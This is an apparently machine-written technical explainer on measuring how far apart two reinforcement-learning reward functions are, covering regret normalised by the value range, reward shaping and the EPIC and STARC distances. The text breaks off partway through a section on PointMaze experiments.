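# Normalising Reward Comparisons by the Range Between the Best and Worst Policy Values

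## Why reward functions cannot be compared by their raw numbers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives a number to each step the agent takes. People write this function by hand or fit it to data about what they want, and either way it can differ from the one they had in mind. Researchers would therefore like to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one function's numbers from the other's is a poor measure, because the important property of a reward function is how it ranks the possible ways of behaving, and very different numbers can produce exactly the same ranking.

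### States, actions and the value of a policy

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition, and the reward function R assigns it the number R(s, a, s′). The model also includes a probability distribution over starting states and a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later.

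A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The policy value J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards that policy π collects from the starting states:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

An optimal policy is one that makes this as large as possible.

For example, an environment might have one state and three actions, a, b and c, each of which leads back to the same state. The discount is 0.9, and the reward function R1 = (1, 0.8, 0) gives 1 for a, 0.8 for b and 0 for c. Always taking a is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, always taking b is worth 8, and always taking c is worth 0. A policy that takes a with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.4 is worth 6.

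We can also calculate these values from a policy's occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy makes each transition, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. For "always a" it is (10, 0, 0), and for the 60/40 mixture it is (6, 0, 4). Multiplying each entry by the reward for that transition and adding the results gives J. J is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, which we rely on later.

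Regret is the value lost under one reward function by following one policy instead of another, J1(π1) − J1(π2). Under R1, the regret of always taking b instead of a is 2, and the regret of always taking c instead of a is 10. Usually π2 comes from optimising a different reward function, so regret measures the value lost by optimising the wrong one. Regret is in the units of the reward, so multiplying R1 by 100 turns the regret of 2 into 200 without changing the agent's choices or their ranking. A regret of 2 therefore means little unless it is divided by some measure of scale. One candidate is the value range, the highest policy value minus the lowest.

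### Why anyone compares two reward functions

A reward function is easy to write down for a board game, but not for most other tasks. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to put a peg in a hole using camera images. The job is simple, but engineers usually have to learn the reward function from data, which may be demonstrations by an expert or people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts. The learned function only approximates the one the designers intended, so they need to know how good the approximation is.

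The common test, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Training takes a lot of computation, and if the agent behaves badly, the test doesn't show whether the reward function was bad or the agent failed to optimise a good one. Good behaviour also doesn't prove that the learned reward matches the user's preferences. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward puts A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, so the test finds nothing wrong. If A later becomes unreachable, the same agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. In the three-action example, the reward function (1, 0, 0.8) has this fault. It agrees with R1 that a is best, so the fault won't show in an agent trained on it while action a is available.

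Checking the learned reward against held-out data takes fewer resources, but *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a check covers only situations like those in the data. An agent that optimises the reward hard will tend to reach situations unlike them.

Comparing the two reward functions directly avoids the training step but requires a reference reward. Benchmarks usually have a known true reward, but real applications rarely do. For those, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and looking for clusters, reasoning that a result several methods reach independently is more likely to be correct. That seems reasonable, though methods that share their data, or a mistaken assumption about the people who produced it, could agree closely and all be wrong.

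### How the ordinary distance fails

The L2, or straight-line, distance between two reward functions is the square root of the sum of their squared differences over all transitions. Two rewards can be far apart by this measure and still rank policies the same way, or be close together and rank them in opposite orders.

R1 and 100R1 = (100, 80, 0) rank all policies identically, because every policy is worth exactly 100 times as much under 100R1. Yet their L2 distance is about 127, and a larger multiplier would increase it without limit. The L2 distance between 0.001R1 and −0.001R1 is only about 0.0026, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. If an engineer's true reward were 0.001R1, under which a is the best action and c the worst, and they used L2 distance to choose between R1 and −0.001R1 as a substitute, they would choose −0.001R1, and the agent would always take c.

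The only exception to the second failure is a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same value and so has no ranking to reverse. The *STARC* paper states the exception as "unless R is constant". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace "constant" with "trivial". This is the accurate condition, because a reward can vary greatly between transitions and still give every policy the same value.

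Dividing each reward function by its own length before taking the L2 distance removes the difference between R1 and 100R1, but it can still make opposite preferences look nearly identical. Adding 100 to every entry turns R1 into (101, 100.8, 100) and −R1 into (99, 99.2, 100). In this example, adding the same number to every reward raises all policy values equally, so these two still rank policies in opposite orders. After division by length, however, both are close to (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), because the shared constant is much larger than the differences between entries. The distance between them is less than 0.01, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. A sensible comparison has to remove every difference that doesn't affect the ranking, which requires knowing what those differences are.

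### Three changes that leave the ranking alone

In a fixed environment there are three, and they can be combined freely.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number k:

R2(s, a, s′) = k · R1(s, a, s′)

All policy values grow by the factor k. The pair R1 and 100R1 is an example.

**Potential shaping** goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and set

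R2(s, a, s′) = R1(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to each step's reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, these extra terms cancel in pairs. For example, the γΦ(s₁) added on the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, the negative of the average potential of the starting states.

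For example, suppose an agent starts in a far room with potential 0, next to a near room with potential 5, and γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 4.5 to the reward for walking to the near room. It subtracts 5 for walking back, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the round trip gains nothing. Staying in the near room forever loses 0.5 a step, which also adds up to 4.5 once discounted. These shaping terms alone form a trivial reward that is not constant. The three-action example has only one state, so shaping can only add a constant. A potential of −10 adds 1 to each reward, giving (2, 1.8, 1), and raises the three values from 10, 8 and 0 to 20, 18 and 10.

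**Next-state redistribution** came later, from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, who call it S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward of every state and action the same:

E[R2(s, a, S′)] = E[R1(s, a, S′)] for every s and a

Here S′ is the random next state. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both cases, changing the rewards to 2 and 0 does not alter the value of any policy. Rewards on transitions that never happen can change to any value. This is the only one of the three changes that depends on the transition dynamics. If the probability of reaching the state with reward 2 rises from 50% to 90%, the original reward still averages 1 but the new one averages 1.8,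 and the two reward functions may no longer rank policies alike.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

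The three-action example shows why the theorem holds. Under R1, always taking b is worth 8, and so is a mixture that takes a 80% of the time and c 20%. Any reward function with the same ranking of policies must preserve that tie, so it must place b exactly four-fifths of the way from c to a. The rewards for a and c therefore determine the reward for b, and the function can differ from R1 only by a shift and a positive scaling. The reward function (1, 0.5, 0) also orders the actions a, b, c, but it ranks some policies differently. Under R1, always taking b is worth 8 and a 60/40 mixture of a and c is worth 6, but under (1, 0.5, 0) the mixture ranks higher, at 0.6 compared with 0.5 for b.

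The general proof is similar. Because J is linear in the occupancy measure, the only way to change J and keep the order of every pair of policies is to multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. Scaling the reward multiplies J, and shaping with a potential on the starting states adds the constant. Skalse and Abate then count dimensions to show that two reward functions with the same J differ only by shaping and redistribution. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| expected rewards, one for each state-action pair. The occupancy measures span |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 dimensions, which leaves |S| − 1 dimensions in which the expected rewards can change without affecting J. Shaping with potentials that average zero over the starting states produces an (|S| − 1)-dimensional family of such changes, which therefore includes all of them.

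Two conditions in the theorem are easy to miss. It concerns the ranking of all policies, which is stricter than having the same optimal ones. For example, R1 and (1, 0, 0.8) have the same optimal policy but rank other policies differently. The theorem also concerns one environment at a time. Two reward functions can rank policies alike under all dynamics without being related by scaling and shaping, even though redistribution is the only change that depends on the dynamics. Skalse and Abate give an example. One reward function gives 1 if a certain action in a certain state leads to one place and 0.5 if it leads to another. A second reverses these two rewards, and both give 0 for any other transition. Whatever the dynamics, each function rewards taking that action in that state, so the two always rank policies alike, but no scaling and shaping turns one into the other.

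### Distances that can be zero

A distance that respects all this has to put R1 and 100R1 at distance zero, although they are different functions. A metric in the mathematical sense cannot do so, because it must be positive between any two distinct objects. The looser notion is a pseudometric, a function d that is never negative and satisfies

- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

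but may also be zero between different objects. The last condition, the triangle inequality, has a practical use that Gleave and colleagues describe. If the true reward is expensive to consult, a benchmark's makers can build a proxy once and establish that it lies within some small distance ε of the truth. Anyone can then measure a learned reward against the proxy, knowing that its distance from the true reward is at most ε more. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, and the later STARC family are both pseudometrics.

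Being a pseudometric is a weak requirement. As Skalse and Abate note, a distance that is 0 when two reward functions are equivalent and 1 when they are not always meets it. That distance puts (1, 0.79, 0) as far from R1 as −R1 is. Yet someone who uses (1, 0.79, 0) to choose between two policies can lose at most 0.1 under R1, by giving up "always b" for a mixture of a and c with value 7.9, while someone who uses −R1 can lose 10. A useful distance should grade reward functions by such losses, but these losses are in the units of R1, and under 100R1 the same two mistakes would give losses of 10 and 1,000.

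## The range between best and worst policy values as a unit

Dividing each loss by the value range removes the units. For a reward function R in a given environment, the value range is the value of the best policy minus the value of the worst:

value range = max J(π) − min J(π)

where the maximum and the minimum run over all policies. Normalised regret is regret divided by the value range. If an agent follows π2 instead of π1, its normalised regret under R1 is

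[J1(π1) − J1(π2)] / [max J1 − min J1]

In the three-action example, the value range is 10 − 0 = 10, so the regret of 2 from taking b instead of a is a normalised regret of 0.2. Using (1, 0.79, 0) loses 0.1, which is a normalised regret of 0.01, and using −R1 loses 10, which is a normalised regret of 1. Both normalised regrets are the same under 100R1, because the losses and the value range, which is now 1,000, are all 100 times larger.

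When π1 is the best policy, normalised regret runs from 0, if π2 is equally good, to 1, if π2 is the worst policy. For other pairs it can be negative, since π2 may be better than π1. Skalse and colleagues prefer normalised regret to plain regret because it measures how much the agent loses relative to the total it could have had.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the same unit in a slightly different form in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They rescale every reward function so that the worst policy is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. "Always b" is then worth 0.8, and its normalised regret is the remaining 0.2. They study agents that optimise a flawed substitute for the true reward. As such an agent optimises harder, the true value sometimes rises at first and then falls. They measure this fall on the rescaled values and call it the normalised drop height. A drop of 0.3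 is therefore the same share of the attainable range in a four-cell grid as in a random environment with 512 states.

A trivial reward has a value range of zero, so its normalised regret, which divides by that range, is undefined. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if it bounds worst-case normalised regret from above. To avoid dividing by zero, they write the definition with the value range as a factor in the upper limit on regret. For a trivial reward, both sides of the inequality are then zero, so it holds.

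### Why the harmless changes cancel

Multiplying R1 by 100 and adding 5 gives (105, 85, 5). The three values become 1,050, 850 and 50. Taking b instead of a lowers the value by 200, which is again 0.2 of the range of 1,000.

The same happens with any combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution. Scaling by k multiplies every J by k, shaping shifts every J by the same amount, and next-state redistribution does not change J. The added 5 is also a form of shaping, because a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds c to every reward, as Skalse and Abate point out.

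Together the three changes turn J1 into J2(π) = kJ1(π) + C, with the same k and C for every policy. Therefore

[J2(π1) − J2(π2)] / [max J2 − min J2] = k[J1(π1) − J1(π2)] / k[max J1 − min J1]

C disappears from each difference, and k then cancels from the fraction.

The cancellation of C assumes that runs never end. If a run stops after T steps, the shaped return is the original return plus γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, *Calculus on MDPs*, 2022), and the term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent ends up. In the earlier example, where the far room has potential 0 and the near room has potential 5, shaping adds about 1.74 more to the return if a ten-step run ends in the near room rather than the far room. After 50 steps the difference is below 0.03. Shaping can therefore change estimates of the normalised regret based on short recorded runs, although in theory it does not change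 the normalised regret itself.

### The value range as a width

There is also a geometric way to see the value range. It starts from the occupancy measure η, the list of discounted frequencies introduced earlier, which in symbols is

η(s, a, s′) = Σ γᵗ · P(s_t = s, a_t = a, s_{t+1} = s′), summed over all time steps t

If R is listed in the same order as η, J is the dot product η · R, so computing J requires R only at the last step.

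In the three-action example, the three entries of an occupancy measure are nonnegative and sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Every such triple is attainable, so the occupancy measures fill a triangle with corners at (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action. The 60/40 mixture of a and c, at (6, 0, 4), lies on the edge between the first and third corners.

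In larger environments, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners in any number of dimensions. Karwowski and colleagues state that it is the smallest convex shape containing the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. Its dimension is |S|(|A| − 1), which is 2 for one state and three actions. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that the corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. Since J is linear in η, it reaches its highest and lowest values at corners, so randomising between actions never extends the value range.

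The value range is the polytope's width in the direction of R multiplied by the length of R. The width is the distance between two parallel planes, perpendicular to R, that touch the polytope on opposite sides, one at the best policy and the other at the worst. For R1, the length is √(1² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.28 and the width is about 7.81, so the value range is 10.

Finding the best policy means maximising a linear function over a polytope, which is a linear programme. Standard software can solve it without checking every corner, which would be impractical in most environments. With 32 states and 4 actions, there are 4³², or about 18 billion billion, deterministic policies. A second linear programme, with the sign of the reward reversed, finds the worst policy.

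The geometry also explains why constants cancel. Adding 5 to every reward adds the vector (5, 5, 5), which is perpendicular to the triangle. The triangle has no thickness in that direction, so the addition does not change the value range. In any environment, the trivial rewards are exactly the directions in which the polytope has no thickness.

### Why the value range is a norm on canonicalised rewards

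A norm is a measure of the length of a vector. To qualify, a function n must satisfy four axioms:

- n(R) is never negative.
- n(R) is zero only when R is zero everywhere.
- n(αR) = |α| · n(R) for every number α.
- n(R1 + R2) ≤ n(R1) + n(R2).

The value range fails the second axiom because the reward function (5, 5, 5) is not zero but has a value range of zero. The same is true of every other nonzero trivial reward, and there are many of them. Skalse and Abate show that shaping accounts for |S| dimensions of the space of reward functions and redistribution for another |S||A|(|S| − 1), with no overlap. For 32 states and 4 actions, the two together account for 4,000 of the 4,096 dimensions. The remaining 96 match the dimension of the polytope.

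Canonicalisation removes the surplus dimensions by replacing each reward function with one fixed representative of all those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa et al., 2026) illustrates this, for shaping alone, with an agent that chooses once between two actions, which earn r1 and r2. Both actions lead to the same next state, so shaping adds the same number to both rewards, and only the difference r1 − r2 affects the ranking. A representative can set r2 to zero and r1 to the difference, or centre the two rewards around zero. If the difference is 1, the first rule gives (1, 0) and the second gives (0.5, −0.5). Either rule works if everyone uses the same one.

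Skalse and colleagues also require the canonicalisation to be linear. Skalse and Abate describe one option, which projects each reward function onto the directions parallel to the polytope. In the three-action example, this means subtracting the average of the three rewards, so R1 becomes (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) and (5, 5, 5) becomes (0, 0, 0). The policy values for R1 now run from −6 to 4, so the range is still 10.

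Skalse and colleagues prove that on the representatives the value range satisfies all four axioms.

**It is never negative.** The highest value cannot be below the lowest.

Among canonicalised rewards, only the zero reward has a value range of zero. The zero reward gives every policy the value 0, so its range is zero. Conversely, suppose that a representative R has value range zero. All policies then tie under R, so R ranks them the same way as the zero reward does. By the theorem from the previous section, the two reward functions can differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. Scaling leaves the zero reward unchanged, so they can differ only by shaping and redistribution. But canonicalisation keeps only one representative of all the reward functions connected by these two changes, so R must be the zero reward.

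Multiplying the reward by α multiplies every policy value J by α, so the range between the highest and lowest J is multiplied by |α|. If α is negative, the best and worst policies also swap places. The published proof treats this norm axiom as trivial and mistakenly writes α where the paper's own definition of a norm has |α|.

**It obeys the triangle inequality.** The best policy for R1 + R2 has to serve both reward functions at once, so it cannot do better than the best policy for R1 and the best policy for R2 do separately:

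max(J1 + J2) ≤ max J1 + max J2

In the same way, min(J1 + J2) ≥ min J1 + min J2. Subtracting this inequality from the one for the maximum gives the axiom. When the reward functions conflict, the range of their sum can be much smaller than the sum of their ranges. R1 and (0, 0.5, 1) each have a value range of 10, but their sum (1, 1.3, 1) gives values of 10, 13 and 10, a range of only 3.

The value range needs canonicalisation only to satisfy the second axiom. On the space of all reward functions it satisfies the other three, which makes it a seminorm. On the representatives it satisfies all four and is therefore a norm, so dividing any nonzero representative by its value range produces a reward function with a value range of 1.

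### Why the lower end is the worst policy and not zero

A simpler unit would be the value of the best policy, which amounts to measuring from zero. The trouble is that zero has no fixed meaning here, because adding a constant to every reward moves all the values and leaves the ranking alone. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) calls this a gauge freedom, the physicists' term for a choice of reference that has no observable effect. Anyone may therefore move the zero point, and a unit that starts from zero moves with it. The table shifts R1 by 5, by −0.9 and by −1:

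| Rewards for a, b, c | Values of always a, b, c | Regret of b ÷ best value | Regret of b ÷ value range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8, 0) | 10, 8, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (6, 5.8, 5) | 60, 58, 50 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, −0.1, −0.9) | 1, −1, −9 | 2 | 0.2 |
| (0, −0.2, −1) | 0, −2, −10 | undefined | 0.2 |

All four reward functions rank policies identically, yet in the simpler unit, the best value, the loss from choosing b can be 3% or 200%. Even after canonicalisation, the percentage depends on which representative is chosen. In the two-action example of Liu and colleagues, with no reward after the first step, choosing the worse action loses 100% of the best value under the representative (1, 0) and 200% under (0.5, −0.5).

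The same choice comes up in numerical optimisation. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013), a paper about systems that process streams of data, gives two definitions of a good approximate solution. The absolute definition requires the shortfall v_max − v to be at most εv_max, and applies only if v_max is positive. The relative definition requires the shortfall to be at most ε(v_max − v_min), and applies whatever the sign of v_max. Normalised regret, measured against the best policy, is the smallest ε that satisfies the relative definition.

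The value range also stays the same when the reward changes sign. Under −R1 the values are −10, −8 and 0, so the range is still 10, but the best value falls from 10 to 0. Using the best value's distance from zero as the unit would therefore give a reward function and its opposite different units.

Some policy attains each end of the range, whereas a limit calculated only from the size of the rewards may be unattainable. Suppose an agent can open a door once for a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return with γ = 0.9 can be at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but no policy in this example can earn more than 1. An agent that never opens the door gets none of the available reward, so its normalised regret is 1. Dividing by 10 instead would give 0.1.

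This makes the unit sensitive to options nobody would choose. If the three-action example gains a fourth action with a reward of −99, the worst policy is worth −990 and the value range is 1,000. The normalised regret of taking b instead of a falls from 0.2 to 0.002. Without action c, and with no fourth action, b is the worst option and its normalised regret is 1. The agent gives up a value of 2 in all three cases. Whether 0.002 is a fair description depends on whether the fourth action is a real danger or only something the model happens to allow, but the formula gives the same result either way. Some researchers measure from the value of a random policy instead, which a single extreme option affects less.

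### Equal ranges, unequal stakes

Scaling two reward functions to a value range of 1 treats their stakes as equal, whatever they were before. An agent that takes b instead of a has a normalised regret of 0.2 under R1, under 1,000R1 and under 0.001R1. Skalse and Abate use an extreme case in one of their proofs. For any non-trivial R, the reward functions εR and −εR are at the maximum distance of 1 under their standard STARC distance, which also removes scale, however small ε is. The two functions do rank policies in exactly opposite orders, but if ε is tiny and the rewards are in pounds, even mistaking one for the other and choosing the worst policy costs almost nothing.

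The loss of scale matters most when someone averages normalised regret over several tasks. Suppose a company measures reward in pounds on two tasks, with value ranges of £10 and £1,000, and is choosing between two learned reward functions. The first leads to normalised regrets of 0.2 and 0.05, and the second to 0.05 and 0.15. The second has the lower average, at 0.10 against 0.125, but it loses the company £150.50 in total, compared with £52 for the first.

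No normalisation can recover the stakes from the ranking of policies alone, because R and 1,000R rank policies identically. Recovering them requires outside information, such as knowing that both rewards are in pounds. The company can then report the value range alongside the normalised regret, and multiplying the two gives the loss in pounds. If a reward function's scale is arbitrary, it carries no information about the stakes. When the value range is close to zero, dividing by it can turn a negligible difference, or a small error in the learned rewards, into a normalised regret near 1.

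## EPIC and its relatives: dividing by the size of the reward

Gleave and colleagues believe that EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) was the first method for comparing reward functions without training a policy. EPIC canonicalises both reward functions and then divides each by the typical size of its rewards, rather than by the range between the best and worst policy values. This makes it possible to compute EPIC without knowing any policy's value, but it also means that two reward functions can be very close under EPIC and still have a normalised regret of 1.

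### How EPIC removes shaping

The user first chooses a distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S′ be two independent random states and A a random action. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

This is easier to read with two abbreviations. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from s with a random action and a random destination, and let M be the average of m over all states. Then

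C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

So EPIC shapes R, using m as the potential, and subtracts a constant.

Shaping R with a potential Φ whose average is Φ̄ changes the first term by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It changes m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), so the next two terms change by γ(γΦ̄ − Φ(s′)) and −(γΦ̄ − Φ(s)). When these changes are added, everything that depends on s or s′ cancels, and the change in the last term cancels the remaining constant. Shaping therefore has no effect on the canonical form.

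The two rooms from the first section give a numerical check. With a potential of 0 for the far room, 5 for the near room and γ = 0.9, the shaping terms are 4.5 for walking to the near room, −5 for walking back, −0.5 for staying in the near room and 0 for staying in the far one. If both rooms are equally likely, m is 2.25 for the far room and −2.75 for the near one, and M is −0.25. The canonical reward for walking to the near room is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−2.75) − 2.25 − 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0, and the canonical rewards for the other three transitions are also 0.

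In the three-action example, which has only one state, the formula subtracts the average reward. With all actions equally likely, R1 becomes (0.4, 0.2, −0.6), the same representative as in the last section.

The formula does not include the transition dynamics. EPIC evaluates R on every combination of state, action and next state, including combinations that cannot occur.

### From correlation to length

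To remove the scale, EPIC uses the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over randomly chosen transitions. The distribution of these transitions is the coverage distribution. The correlation is 1 if one set of rewards is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and −1 if the multiple is negative. EPIC turns it into a distance between 0 and 1:

EPIC(R1, R2) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

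Two uncorrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart. The table compares R1 = (1, 0.8, 0) with several reward functions from the first section, giving each action equal weight.

| Compared with R1 | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100R1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.79, 0) | 0.9999 | 0.005 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| (1, 0, 0.8) | −0.14 | 0.76 |
| −R1 | −1 | 1 |

There is an equivalent formula that shows what EPIC divides by. Let ‖R‖ be the weighted L2 norm, the square root of the average squared reward over the coverage distribution. If that distribution picks the state, action and next state independently, from the same distributions that the canonicalisation uses, then canonical rewards average zero. Their standard deviation is then equal to their norm, so

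ρ = E[C(R1) · C(R2)] / (‖C(R1)‖ · ‖C(R2)‖)

Now divide each canonical reward by its norm and call the results x and y. Both have norm 1, and the average of their product is ρ. Therefore

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2E[xy] = 2 − 2ρ = 4 · EPIC(R1, R2)²

and EPIC is half the L2 distance between the two normalised rewards:

EPIC(R1, R2) = ½ ‖ C(R1)/‖C(R1)‖ − C(R2)/‖C(R2)‖ ‖

For R1 the divisor is about 0.43, while the value range is 10. The ratio between them would be harmless if it were constant, but it varies from one reward function to another. Skalse and colleagues point out that the identity also fails if the coverage distribution differs from the one used for the canonicalisation, as the original definition allows.

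### The regret bound, and what dividing it by the range reveals

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward function. Let π1 be optimal for R1 and π2 optimal for R2. Choose K so that, at every time step, each transition is at most K times as likely under either policy as under the coverage distribution. Then

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16K · ‖R1‖ · EPIC(R1, R2) / (1 − γ)

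The factor 16 is the product 2 · 2 · 4. The normalised canonical rewards are 2 · EPIC apart by the identity above, so their average absolute difference is at most 2 · EPIC. A policy may concentrate on the transitions where the rewards differ most, which multiplies the difference by up to K at each step, and summing the discounted steps gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies uses this bound twice, which raises the constant from 2 to 4. Converting back to the original units multiplies the bound by ‖C(R1)‖, which is at most 4‖R1‖ because C(R1) is a sum of four terms, each with norm at most ‖R1‖.

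For R1, with uniform coverage, K is 3 and ‖R1‖ is about 0.74, so the regret is at most 355 times the EPIC distance. For (1, 0.5, 0) that limit is 59, although the value range is only 10 and the actual regret is 0, because both reward functions put action a first. Stopping the proof before its last step leaves ‖C(R1)‖ in place of 4‖R1‖ and lowers the limit to 8.6, which is below the value range. K can be very large in larger environments, because uniform coverage guarantees only that it is at most |S|²|A|, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions.

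So the bound is loose, but it implies that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does. Gleave and colleagues extend this result to continuous states and actions if the rewards vary smoothly. Skalse and colleagues extend the finite version to any two policies π1 and π2 where π2 does at least as well as π1 under R2, with an unspecified constant in place of 16K/(1 − γ).

All of this concerns regret in the units of R1. Dividing both sides by the value range gives

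normalised regret ≤ 16K/(1 − γ) × ‖R1‖ / (max J1 − min J1) × EPIC(R1, R2)

The middle factor, the ratio of norm to range, has no upper limit. Adding 1,000 to every reward raises the norm by about 1,000 but does not change the range. Using ‖C(R1)‖ instead solves that problem, because canonicalisation removes constants and shaping. It does not remove next-state redistribution, so raising the reward on a transition that never happens can still increase the norm without limit while every policy value stays the same.

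If an agent loses ε and the range is barely more than ε, the agent has lost almost as much as it could, however large ‖R1‖ is. Skalse and colleagues therefore prefer a bound that uses the range.

### Opposite preferences at a distance of 0.01

They also prove that, in any environment with at least two states and two actions, no constant multiple of the EPIC distance is an upper bound on normalised regret, so the problem is with EPIC itself and not only with this bound. The following example has the same structure as their proof.

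An environment has two rooms and two actions, a and b. Either action always takes the agent to the other room. Staying in the same room is impossible, but a reward function still assigns a reward to that transition.

| Transition | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the other room with a | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Move to the other room with b | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stay in the same room with a (impossible) | 1 | 1 |
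| Stay in the same room with b (impossible) | −1 | −1 |

With γ = 0.9, always taking a is worth 0.1 under R3 and always taking b is worth −0.1, so the value range is 0.2. Under R4 the values are reversed. An agent that optimises R4 always takes b, the worst policy under R3, so its normalised regret is 1.

With uniform distributions, canonicalisation leaves both functions unchanged, because the rewards for a and b cancel in every average. Each function is the sum of a shared part, on the impossible transitions, and an opposed part, on the possible ones. The two parts are orthogonal, since no transition has a nonzero reward in both. If we rescale the functions so that the shared part has norm 1, then the opposed part has norm 0.01 and each function has norm √(1 + 0.01²), or about 1.00005. The difference between the functions is twice the opposed part, so its norm is 0.02. The EPIC distance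 is half of 0.02/1.00005, or about 0.01.

This is consistent with the regret bound, which allows a loss of about 9 here, while the actual loss is 0.2. If the small rewards shrink from 0.01 to 0.0001, the bound, the actual loss and the EPIC distance all fall by a factor of 100, but the normalised regret remains 1.

Gleave and colleagues recommend leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution, and do so in a small gridworld. This repair works for R3 and R4, whose correlation over the possible transitions is −1. But the canonicalisation still averages over impossible transitions if it treats all next states as equally likely. Suppose the shared part instead gives 1 for staying in the first room and −1 for staying in the second, whatever the action. Then m is 0.5 for the first room and −0.5 for the second. In both reward functions, canonicalisation adds −0.95 to the reward for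 every move from the first room to the second and 0.95 for every move back. These additions are much larger than 0.01, so the EPIC distance is again about 0.01.

### The case for ignoring the dynamics

EPIC's supporters can reply that these transitions are impossible only in this environment. If someone later builds a door that lets the agent stay in a room, R3 and R4 will agree about almost everything that matters. EPIC doesn't require knowing the transition dynamics, and its bound applies even to environments that don't exist yet, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur there.

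Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions for a 3 × 3 grid, called Path and Cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both have the same optimal policy, so a test that trains agents in that grid could wrongly treat them as equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27.

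They also argue that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. Their example is an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, so all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. This works only for rewards that ignore the agent's action, but one such pair is enough. Dividing by the value range does not avoid the problem. Suppose two reward functions differ only in the reward for entering state C. In an environment where no action affects how often the agent enters C, they rank all policies the same way, even if the agent's other choices make the value range large. In another environment, the same difference could change which policy is best. A distance that ignores the dynamics has the same value in both environments, so it cannot be a tight measure of regret in each.

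That defence does not cover every case. The first section described two reward functions that give 1 and 0.5 for the outcomes of one action, in opposite orders. No future environment can separate them, yet their EPIC distance is 0.36 with two states, two actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.9. Skalse and colleagues use a pair of this kind to show that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. Their STARC distances bound normalised regret from both sides, but only for one environment at a time.

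### Does EPIC predict how well policies do?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task in which the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions from data generated using the true reward. One came from regression on the true rewards, another from preferences between short recordings, and two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers rewards from expert demonstrations. One AIRL model used only states and the other also used actions. A fifth reward function, Mirage, was designed to mislead. It matched the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal.

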